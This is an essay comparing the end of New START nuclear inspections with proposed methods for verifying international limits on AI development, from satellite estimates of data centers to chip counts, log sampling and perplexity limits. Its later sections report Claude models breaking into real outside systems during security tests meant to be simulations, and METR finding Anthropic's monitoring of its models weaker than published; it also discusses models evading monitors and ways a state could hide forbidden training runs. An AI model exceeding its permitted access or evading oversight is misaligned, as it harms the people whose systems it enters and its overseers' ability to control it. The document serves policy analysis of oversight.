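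The "high confidence" finding is stronger evidence for the sceptics. At the end of 2024, more than four years after the last inspection and more than two after the last declaration, officials were still highly confident that Russia had not broken out of the treaty on a large scale. By the 1970s standard of catching militarily significant violations in time, verification was still working. The department did not publish its reasons, which may be in the report's classified annex. Satellites could not see the warheads, but adding 500 would have meant moving them from storage and working on many missiles. Satellites or intercepted communications might well have detected an effort of that size.

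In a 2023 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Schneider dismissed the reassuring findings for 2022 as "little more than wishful thinking." Schneider also called New START's verification rules the weakest since SALT II, so the paper was not a defense of the inspections that had stopped.

Few independent analysts seem willing to call inspections dispensable. The Federation of American Scientists comes closest by proposing verification through remote sensing, but it describes inspections and formal data exchange as "preferable". The proposal covers launchers and bombers, which satellites can count, but a limit on the warheads actually loaded would be much harder to check this way.

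### Without limits or promises

The Senate had asked for a finding on Russian compliance by 31 January each year. Neither *The Aftermath* nor the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, both written around the time the treaty expired, mentions a finding for 2025. If the State Department wrote one, it does not seem to have published it.

Officials' statements in 2026 were less specific. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that Washington was "no longer bound" by the limits and that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty in full, according to RFE/RL. His main complaint was that the treaty had covered only two of six categories of forces, counting strategic and theatre forces separately for the United States, Russia and China. In March Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the treaty "outdated" while opening a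 hearing, according to the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). He listed Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, nuclear-powered torpedoes and new cruise missiles as threats, but did not allege that Russia was adding warheads to its older missiles.

Gebara (2026), the Air Force general responsible for nuclear planning, also did not mention a Russian build-up in his statement to the House, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*. He wrote that the United States and Russia had no formal nuclear limits for the first time in over 50 years, and he described Russia's modernisation at some length. Because a general asking Congress for money would have had a motive to mention a build-up, the omission is some evidence that Washington had not detected one by April, though he may have kept such intelligence for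 a closed session.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. That would raise its total from 1,549 to about 2,150 to 2,250, roughly 40 to 45 percent above the old limit, not counting any extra weapons on bombers. This would take time because each submarine would have to return to port. In Grajewski's simpler example, Russia gains over 500 warheads by putting two more on half its missiles.

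She considers uploading more likely than a build-up of new missiles, because the war in Ukraine has strained Russian industry. The plant at Votkinsk has raised its output of Iskander short-range missiles from about 72 a year to an estimated 500 to 600, and these compete with the Yars for propellant, casings and quality control. In her account, uploading needs no new launchers or visible changes at the bases, and Moscow could to some extent deny it now that inspectors are gone. Satellites are therefore poorly suited to detecting the kind of expansion she considers more likely.

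Outside estimates cannot replace the lost inspection data. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives the Federation of American Scientists' most recent estimate, for 2025, as about 1,718 deployed warheads. This does not show that Russia had broken the New START limit, because the federation counts the weapons kept at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted one warhead per bomber. Nor can it confirm that Russia was within the limit, because the federation has no more access to Russian missiles than the U.S. government does.

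The promise not to interfere with satellites, which had protected more than verification, lapsed with the treaty. In *Nukes Without Limits*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher warns that if something now blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts might suspect that an attack is under way. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told her that inspections had helped American intelligence to understand how Russia organised its forces. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expected intelligence estimates to widen without inspections.

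When New START's ban on interfering with satellites and other remote monitoring lapsed in 2026, the United States had gone almost six years without inspections and three without Russian data. Until then, Washington could treat jamming or deliberate concealment as a treaty breach, even though Russia claimed to have suspended the treaty, but now it can only object. Nothing in the public statements of 2026 suggests that Russia has begun to interfere, but if it does, analysts who rely on remote monitoring alone will lose more.

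### Why the sequence is a poor experiment

Other things changed at each stage besides the sources of information. Russia's declared warheads rose towards the limit while inspectors were away, so it is hard to tell how much of the new doubt in the 2022 finding came from their absence. If Russia had stayed at 1,400 warheads, the State Department might have kept certifying the warhead limit for years, because verification can be less precise when parties stay well below a treaty's limits.

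During the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty, citing what it called an American aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on it. That gave Russia a reason to keep Americans out of its bases even if it had nothing to hide there, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it would have been in peacetime. The war also gave American officials new reasons to distrust Russian declarations. But it consumed missile-making capacity that Russia might otherwise have used for strategic forces, which made a large violation less likely.

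Satellites have also improved. In 2021 independent analysts discovered new Chinese missile fields that the Pentagon says will hold at least 300 silos. Only intelligence agencies could once have made such a find. American national technical means were presumably better in 2024 than in 2009, though nobody outside the government can say by how much, and the improvement may have made up for part of the loss of inspections. Sharper images help with monitoring silos and launchers but reveal little about what is under a missile's nose covering.

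The largest difficulty is that no one has been able to check the American estimates since 2023. Earlier, the Soviets' destruction of their SS-20s eventually provided a total to compare with the CIA's figures, and Russia's new declarations in 2011 ended the gap after START I. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Any new declarations and inspections would show how many warheads Russia had at that time, but not whether it had stayed under 1,550 in 2024.

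## What satellites and inspectors could each learn at an AI data center

After Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces in 2023, American satellites could still count Russian silos but could not see how many warheads the missiles carried. A government monitoring another country's AI industry would face a similar problem. Satellites can find data centers because they are large and hot, but most of what a treaty might limit happens on the chips inside.

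An AI data center is a building, or several buildings close together, full of chips that train AI models or run them. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Many chips can do both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, ranks them by IT power, the most electricity their computing equipment can draw. In late November 2026, the largest site it knew of was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

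### What shows from above

The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside, as rows of boxes or towers with fans on top. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts also look for backup generators lined up beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. A building of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

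Repeated satellite photographs also show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and install the cooling. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Analysts can therefore use satellites to check a company's public statements, much as they once checked Soviet ones.

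*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied these methods to a campus that Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. In the other zones, they found four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. Some of the fans had coloured "ghosts" in one image, a sign that they were turning, and another image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were operating.

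### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch turned the Horinger photographs into a number of chips in five steps:

1. Its analysts identified the type, size and number of cooling units on the four buildings. They had already used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat such units can remove. They divided the total by a factor for heat that does not come from computers, which gave 286 megawatts of IT power.
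2. They left out the building that was not yet operating and assumed that the others had filled about 76 percent of their racks, the rate reported for the district. This left 170 megawatts.
3. They divided the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. Epoch's figures work out at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and 170,000 ÷ 1.5 is about 113,000 chips.
4. They inferred the types of chip from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and use. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs.
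5. They converted the chips into "H100-equivalents", which measure computing capacity against Nvidia's H100 chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000. The 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Horinger that would mean between about 121 and 238 megawatts, or roughly 80,000 to 160,000 chips if the third step is exactly right. The final estimate is less certain because the type of chip and the share of full racks could also be wrong. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, about the same spread as in American estimates of the Soviet SS-20 stock before the INF Treaty.

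Remote estimates can sometimes be checked against better information. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares remote estimates of that site with chip and power figures that its owner gave in a stock-market filing. The filing implied about 946 megawatts in June 2026, while the cooling equipment suggested about 850 and the power supply about 900. These figures agree well, but Epoch had tuned its cooling model on sites where it had other figures, so the model may be less accurate at an unfamiliar site. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

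Power is easier to estimate remotely than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate of computing capacity at another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. The group had previously assumed that the site had about 101,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now assumed a larger number of less powerful chips on average, a mixture of four types that included 84,000 of Nvidia's H20.

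The same problem would arise at Horinger. If its 170 megawatts supplied chips like those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch's estimate, but its cooling towers could look the same.

### What stays hidden

It is harder to see what the chips are doing than to see the chips themselves. Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, of which average use is typically 60 to 80 percent, but not whether the chips were training a model or serving users. Several companies may also share a site, as Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI do at Colossus 2, and Epoch often cannot tell how much of it each company is using.

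Satellites can put a ceiling on the size of a training run. Epoch puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and that training achieved 40 percent of peak speed. If the whole site worked on one model, it would reach the limit in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 1.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.6 million seconds

or about 18 days. With Epoch's error range, the answer could be anything from 10 to 41 days. This is useful to know, because it tells a government how quickly the site could break the rule. But a site that had spent those 18 days answering users' questions would look much the same from above.

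A data center looks the same from outside whether or not its AI safeguards are running. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in 2026 that these filters had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models through those platforms. Neither a photograph of a data center nor an inspector who only counted chips could have revealed the gap.

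Satellites also miss whole sites. Epoch estimated in December 2026 that the data centers it tracks hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably unlisted rather than secret, since Epoch concentrates on large new sites, most of them American. Still, Epoch finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to discover, and a cheater might not need one that large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could train a large model together. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, each group would need only 7.5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on following the chips from the few companies that make them rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

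Governments know more than Epoch does because they have spies, intercepted communications, and in some cases customs records of chip shipments. These sources might reveal what a site is doing, but a treaty could not rely on them.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to check that the declared work is what the host claims and follows the rules, and that no chips are doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. The same questions of correctness and completeness arose over missiles.

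Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart think they could do this now, and could install cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. If the declaration listed each chip's serial number, inspectors could check a random sample instead of reading every number. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. American teams in Russia could count the warheads on only ten missiles a year, so data centers would be much easier to sample. Sampling might still be disruptive, because a chip usually sits under a cooling plate and an inspector might have to stop the server to read its number. Inspectors would also have to open racks at random to look for unlisted chips, since checking the list would not reveal them.

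The count would replace the weakest steps in Epoch's estimate. Inspectors at Wuhu could have learned which chips were there by opening a few dozen racks.

Inspectors could also look at how the chips are connected. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a group of chips serving users mainly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside. A hypothetical example shows why this might work. A group that serves 10,000 users at once, and sends each of them 50 fragments of words a second at four bytes apiece, sends out 2 megabytes a second, well within a limit of 10 megabytes a second. If several groups were training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each group would have to send out an update for the whole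 model repeatedly. At one byte per parameter, a single update would take about 28 hours under the same limit.

The limit would weaken as engineers learned to train with less communication. If they compressed the updates a hundredfold, each would take 17 minutes to send, and 10,000 of them would take just under four months. Inspectors would have to lower the limit over time and check that nobody had added a cable after they left. The limit would also do little to stop a company from improving an existing model within one group of chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover inference and the later stages of training.

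Inspectors could leave devices to monitor the chips between visits. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work, and sensors that would record physical signs such as power use. Both governments would have to examine and trust the devices. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor next to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The host would probably object to some of this, as the Soviets objected to the X-ray machine at Votkinsk and its tapes. The data recorded at an AI data center could include a company's most valuable secrets.

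Finally, inspectors could check the host's records by repeating some of the work. The host would keep a log of every job its chips had run. Inspectors would choose jobs at random, run parts of them again on a small cluster that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If a tenth of the entries were false, 50 random checks would find at least one about 99.5 percent of the time, assuming a false entry always failed the check.

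That condition is hard to meet. The same model can give slightly different results when it runs twice, so a mismatch does not always mean cheating. A cheater could also write code that passes the check but deliberately wastes time. If a job could finish in 60 hours and the host logged 100, the log would be reproducible but still hide 40 hours of other work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and accurately estimating how long a job should take as unsolved problems.

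After checking the log, inspectors would add up the chip-hours of verified work. Horinger's 113,000 chips have about 81 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work accounted for 95 percent of them, about 4 million would remain, equal to 5,650 chips running all month. This is more than the 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart, so even a 5 percent gap at one large site could matter.

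Inspectors could also interview engineers, and a treaty could protect people who report violations. Both methods have precedents and could expose a violation at any stage. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart broadly agree on how much remains to be done:

| Method | What it could establish | What it still needs |
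|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How many chips a site has, of which types, and whether any leave | Permission to enter |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Legal protection and some preparation |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Small changes to existing equipment, and monitoring |
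| Secure processors beside the chips | What the chips are computing, and with which others | Design and testing, which Scher and Thiergart thought might take under two years for one version |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether activity matches the declared work | Suitable devices, and software to interpret what they record |
| Re-running logged jobs | Whether the log is true | A cluster both sides trust, and defences against faked code |
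| Security features inside the chips | A trustworthy record of the chips' activity | Much stronger protection against tampering by a state, and perhaps new chips |

Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. This favours inspectors in the near term, but it also means that the methods ready now are the most intrusive, since a visitor who can examine the wiring and the records may also be able to steal something. Baker and colleagues want devices that reveal only whether the rules are being kept, which would hide a company's code as the covers hid the shape of warheads.

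### Why one visit would prove less than a warhead count

A warhead count applied only to the day inspectors made it, but missile loads changed slowly, and the host had to freeze them soon after inspectors named a base. A data center's operator, by contrast, could halt a forbidden training run in minutes, save the unfinished model, and have the chips serving customers by the time inspectors arrived.

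Suppose a site spends 20 days a year on such a run. An inspector who arrives unannounced on a random day has about a 5 percent chance of arriving during it, and ten such visits a year have about a 43 percent chance. If the host has a few hours' notice and uses it to pause the run, the chance falls close to zero however many visits there are. Devices that recorded the site's activity all year would cover all 20 days of the run, and the host could not avoid them by pausing it.

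The closest precedent is the continuous American watch at the Votkinsk gate. At a data center, inspectors would visit mainly to install the monitoring devices, check their seals and look into anything odd in their records. Counting chips is an exception, because somebody has to carry a chip out of the building to remove it, so a yearly count with cameras in between might be enough.

Models are harder to account for than missiles. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single portable drive. When American inspectors watched a Soviet crew destroy an SS-20, they knew that the missile was gone, but if they watched an engineer delete a model, they could not know whether another copy existed. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep a model from leaving its data center, and then monitoring that data center closely.

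### Measurements without an agreed standard

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They give the example of the neutron detector that helped inspectors tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25. They write that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens, and that researchers who try to explain how models work internally have not produced evidence that their whole field would accept.

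Their argument is strongest for rules about what a model might do. If a treaty required models to refuse to help with biological weapons, verifiers would first have to know that they were testing the model actually in use, and then they would need a test that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart think that secure areas within chips could help with the first problem, but they describe the science of testing models as at an early stage. The argument is weaker for rules about computing, because inspectors can count or measure chips, cables and kilowatts.

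Baker and colleagues caution that even if verifiers could prove that a training run stayed under a set number of operations, someone would still have to show that the number was related to the danger. Warhead limits had a milder form of this problem, since everyone agreed that a warhead was dangerous.

Fujimoto and Benz also overstate how settled the nuclear standards were. In the dispute over Soviet test yields, the two governments reached an agreed measurement only by making it together. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI.

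### METR and the examples the public did not see

There has been one partial test of what an outsider learns from better access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed, among other dangers, whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Anthropic judged this risk to be low. It left some material out of the public version but gave a fuller internal version to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

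*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to the company's safeguards or training. It thought Anthropic's report fell well short of confidently ruling out misaligned models. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also persuaded METR that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

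A reader of the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly. The withheld examples changed METR's view of one safeguard but not the overall conclusion. In this small case, direct evidence corrected a remote estimate, and it concerned the kind of fact that no satellite could supply.

METR's reviewers, however, were not inspectors in the treaty sense. They worked only from a document Anthropic had written, like a government that receives a more detailed declaration but cannot visit the base. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no cuts and that its comments led only to minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. But a rival government would hardly accept such a power, and the public has only the two organisations' word that Anthropic did not use it.

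METR had more access for its next review, published in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supplied extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. It could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether they significantly affected the support for any finding. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

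Preparing for METR also exposed a mistake in Anthropic's own search for incidents. In July, after scanning about 141,000 records of its models' work, the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records for METR in August came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

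## Which other benefits would carry over to inspecting AI facilities

Anthropic's discovery of the fourth incident shows that outside access can be useful even when the outsiders discover nothing themselves, as supporters of missile inspections had long argued. Those supporters credited inspections with confirmation, deterrence, predictability and contacts, as well as facts seen on the spot. How far these benefits would carry over to AI depends first on what inspectors could do at AI facilities, which only proposals have described so far.

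### Two plans for AI inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building AI far smarter than people until researchers know how to control it. The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

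Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors to go inside them. Inspections would become less frequent as these monitors came into use. Governments would look for undeclared chips by combining intelligence, supply records, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, and governments would check compliance mainly through interviews and whistleblowers.

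Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a slower route through four institutions. Countries would regulate AI nationally, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, would certify their rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without that certification. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project to develop AI.

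Inspections come late in Belfield's plan. Companies would first report their large data centers, and auditors would then receive regular reports on how the chips were used. A country's own regulators would visit only "in time", to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips and whether the reports were true. The international agency would try out audits and inspections in the last of its five phases. Companies would therefore have some practice with inspectors from their own government before foreign ones arrived.

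### Confirmation that others can use

Either government could cite a signed INF inspection report without exposing a spy or a satellite. This advantage would probably be larger for AI, because a government's best information about a rival's unreleased models would come from spies or hacked networks, which it would be reluctant to reveal. Baker and colleagues include intelligence among their layers of verification, but note that third parties would find its results harder to check. Evidence about buildings is an exception, because anyone can buy satellite photographs of them.

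Inspectors' findings can help outsiders only if the host lets the inspectors share them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, reports that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the removed material had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore cannot retrace the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

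A treaty could limit the signed report to the number of chips of each type, the condition of the seals, and the share of the site's chip-hours that inspectors had matched to declared work. Belfield describes an even narrower check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was free, so the host would have little reason to keep the result secret.

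Both governments would still have to trust the instruments. The closest equivalent of the 1988 nuclear measurements would be a joint trial in which each side could measure the same training run, whose size both knew.

### Deterrence when the forbidden work takes hours

Occasional visits would deter less at data centers than at missile bases, since a host could pause a forbidden training run before inspectors arrived. Suppose a country declares 50 large sites and trains a forbidden model at one of them. Ten visits a year to different sites would have a one-in-five chance of including that site. American teams averaged about 44 inspections a year under START I, so inspectors could visit all 50, but they would still have to arrive during the run.

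The draft's limit makes that nearly impossible, because at the speed Epoch gives for Huawei's Horinger campus, the whole site could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in just over four hours.

Inspectors would do better to sample the site's records. They should pick chip-hours at random rather than jobs from a list, because a cheater could hide one enormous run among thousands of small jobs. The table applies the sampling formula used earlier for missiles to a site the size of Horinger that disguises one forbidden run a year.

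| Size of the run, in operations | Time it takes | Share of the year's computing | Chance that 50 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 days | 5 percent | 92 percent | about 60 |
| 10²⁵ | 43 hours | 0.5 percent | 22 percent | about 600 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.3 hours | 0.05 percent | 2 percent | about 6,000 |

These odds assume that inspectors recognise a false entry whenever they check one, which they cannot yet do. Even so, a limit of 10²⁶ looks fairly easy to enforce by sampling, while a limit of 10²⁴ would need nearly constant monitoring. That is a good reason for the draft to begin with continuous access.

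A high computing limit may miss important models, however. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Belfield had described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and warned that the case for computing limits would weaken if training methods improved greatly.

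#### Hidden and rented chips

The ban on keeping more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities would work like the INF Treaty's ban on missiles. Any larger group found outside them would be a violation, whatever the chips were doing. A legal group of 16 would need about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, but thirty such groups could do it in a month if they trained together efficiently.

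The draft therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear item that supplier countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But a register that began now would miss the chips already sold, just as the Americans at the Votkinsk gate could not count the SS-20s that had left before they arrived. For this reason, the draft has an appendix on finding existing chips.

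A cheater could also rent computing abroad. A treaty between only Washington and Beijing would give inspectors no right to enter a data center in a third country, just as inspectors had no right to inspect the SS-23s in East Germany. Belfield wants American companies to report large computing jobs for foreign customers. That would cover American-owned data centers, but a government could rent from a non-American owner. Both plans try to solve this by bringing in nearly every country, the draft through pressure and benefits, and Belfield's through access to chips.

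#### A larger prize

Cheating on New START would have given Russia some extra warheads, which American officials thought would make little difference. A secret lead in AI might be worth far more. In the earlier example from the model by Lippitz and Strait, compliance was worth 0.7 and successful cheating 1, and a 38 percent chance of a response was enough to deter cheating. If the gain from cheating is so large that compliance is worth only 0.3 by comparison, the chance of a response must exceed 88 percent.

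Cheating that brings a response scored 0.2 in that example, but it could also be worth more for AI. The Soviets had to destroy their banned missiles, but a government caught training a banned model might keep a copy. If that raised the score to 0.3 as well, even certain detection would not deter cheating. A response would have to come before the training was finished, or be severe enough to outweigh keeping the model. The draft allows for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting the development of superintelligence.

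If a government shares the fear of Scher and colleagues that a superintelligent system would probably destroy whoever built it, it would see little value in winning the race, and a modest chance of exposure would be enough to deter it from cheating. Inspections would have much less effect on governments that think the danger is exaggerated, which would be more tempted to cheat.

### Predictability and the perplexity limits

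Data centers, like missile forces, take a long time to build, but the models inside them can improve much faster, as OpenAI showed in figures it published in November 2026.

The figures are for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

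log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*ᵢ

A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.70 means the model did about as well as if it had given the right token a 50 percent chance every time. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models and proposed that developers agree on common limits, promising not to pass the first until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026)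 then found that scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.05 that would have taken more than two years at the old rate now takes about four months, so a forecast based on last year's inspection could be badly out of date.

#### Calming a race or feeding one

It is less clear that knowing a rival's progress would calm either country. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government sure of a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be ahead. If it thought its lead could be anywhere from zero to a year, the same pause might lose it the lead, and an inspection that narrowed the range could make the pause possible. But the country behind would also learn the size of the gap, and might spend more to catch up.

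In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki wrote that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing despite the real disadvantage to itself, and concluded that progress was speeding up and would probably keep doing so. A competitor could draw the same conclusion and speed up its own work.

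Limits would reduce the incentive to rush, as they did for missiles. If both countries must stop at the same point, the one behind gains nothing by rushing past it. Inspectors would then help mainly by showing each country that the other had stopped.

#### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported limits of this kind in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say what the first limit would be, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

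Kaplan (2026) answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan had three objections to using loss as a limit, and 凤凰网 gives the figures behind them.

Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Kaplan's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit on loss first, though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. Developers could also change their training, at almost no expense, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second,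 which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Alongside loss, he would track the ability of finished models, their skill at evading monitors, and how much they speed up AI research.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models is strong evidence that perplexity alone would be a poor basis for limits. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which was to base limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

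#### What an inspector would have to check

Satellites cannot photograph perplexity, and a company can keep a model to itself, so nobody outside could estimate its score in the way analysts estimated warheads from flight tests. A perplexity limit would depend on inspectors even more than New START's warhead limit did. They would need to do four things:

1. Bring their own test. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its private code, which other companies do not have. The inspectors' text would have to be new to every developer, and they would need fresh text each time unless they ran the test on a computer that the host could not read.
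2. Make sure that they were testing the company's best model. A host could offer an older one, or one that it had weakened for the occasion, and only the training records would show the difference.
3. Put the scores on a common scale. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim explains, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard and the logarithms add up to 1,050. A model that splits the passage into 1,500 tokens scores 0.70, and one that splits it into 2,000 scores 0.53. Dividing by the number of words would remove the difference.
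4. Measure the computing that went into reinforcement learning, because perplexity misses it.

The last task would again require inspectors to count chip-hours and decide what each was for. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the work that a limit on AI progress should cover. Westover and Sheffield would rather include harmless work than leave out dangerous work. The simplest rule they consider counts everything an AI company does, and inspectors could apply it with little more than a power meter and a list of chips. But they prefer to exempt some safety research and product development, which would require inspectors to judge the purpose of the work. A company could then call its research on stronger models safety research, much as the Heritage Foundation feared that Russia would call its missile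 bases maintenance facilities.

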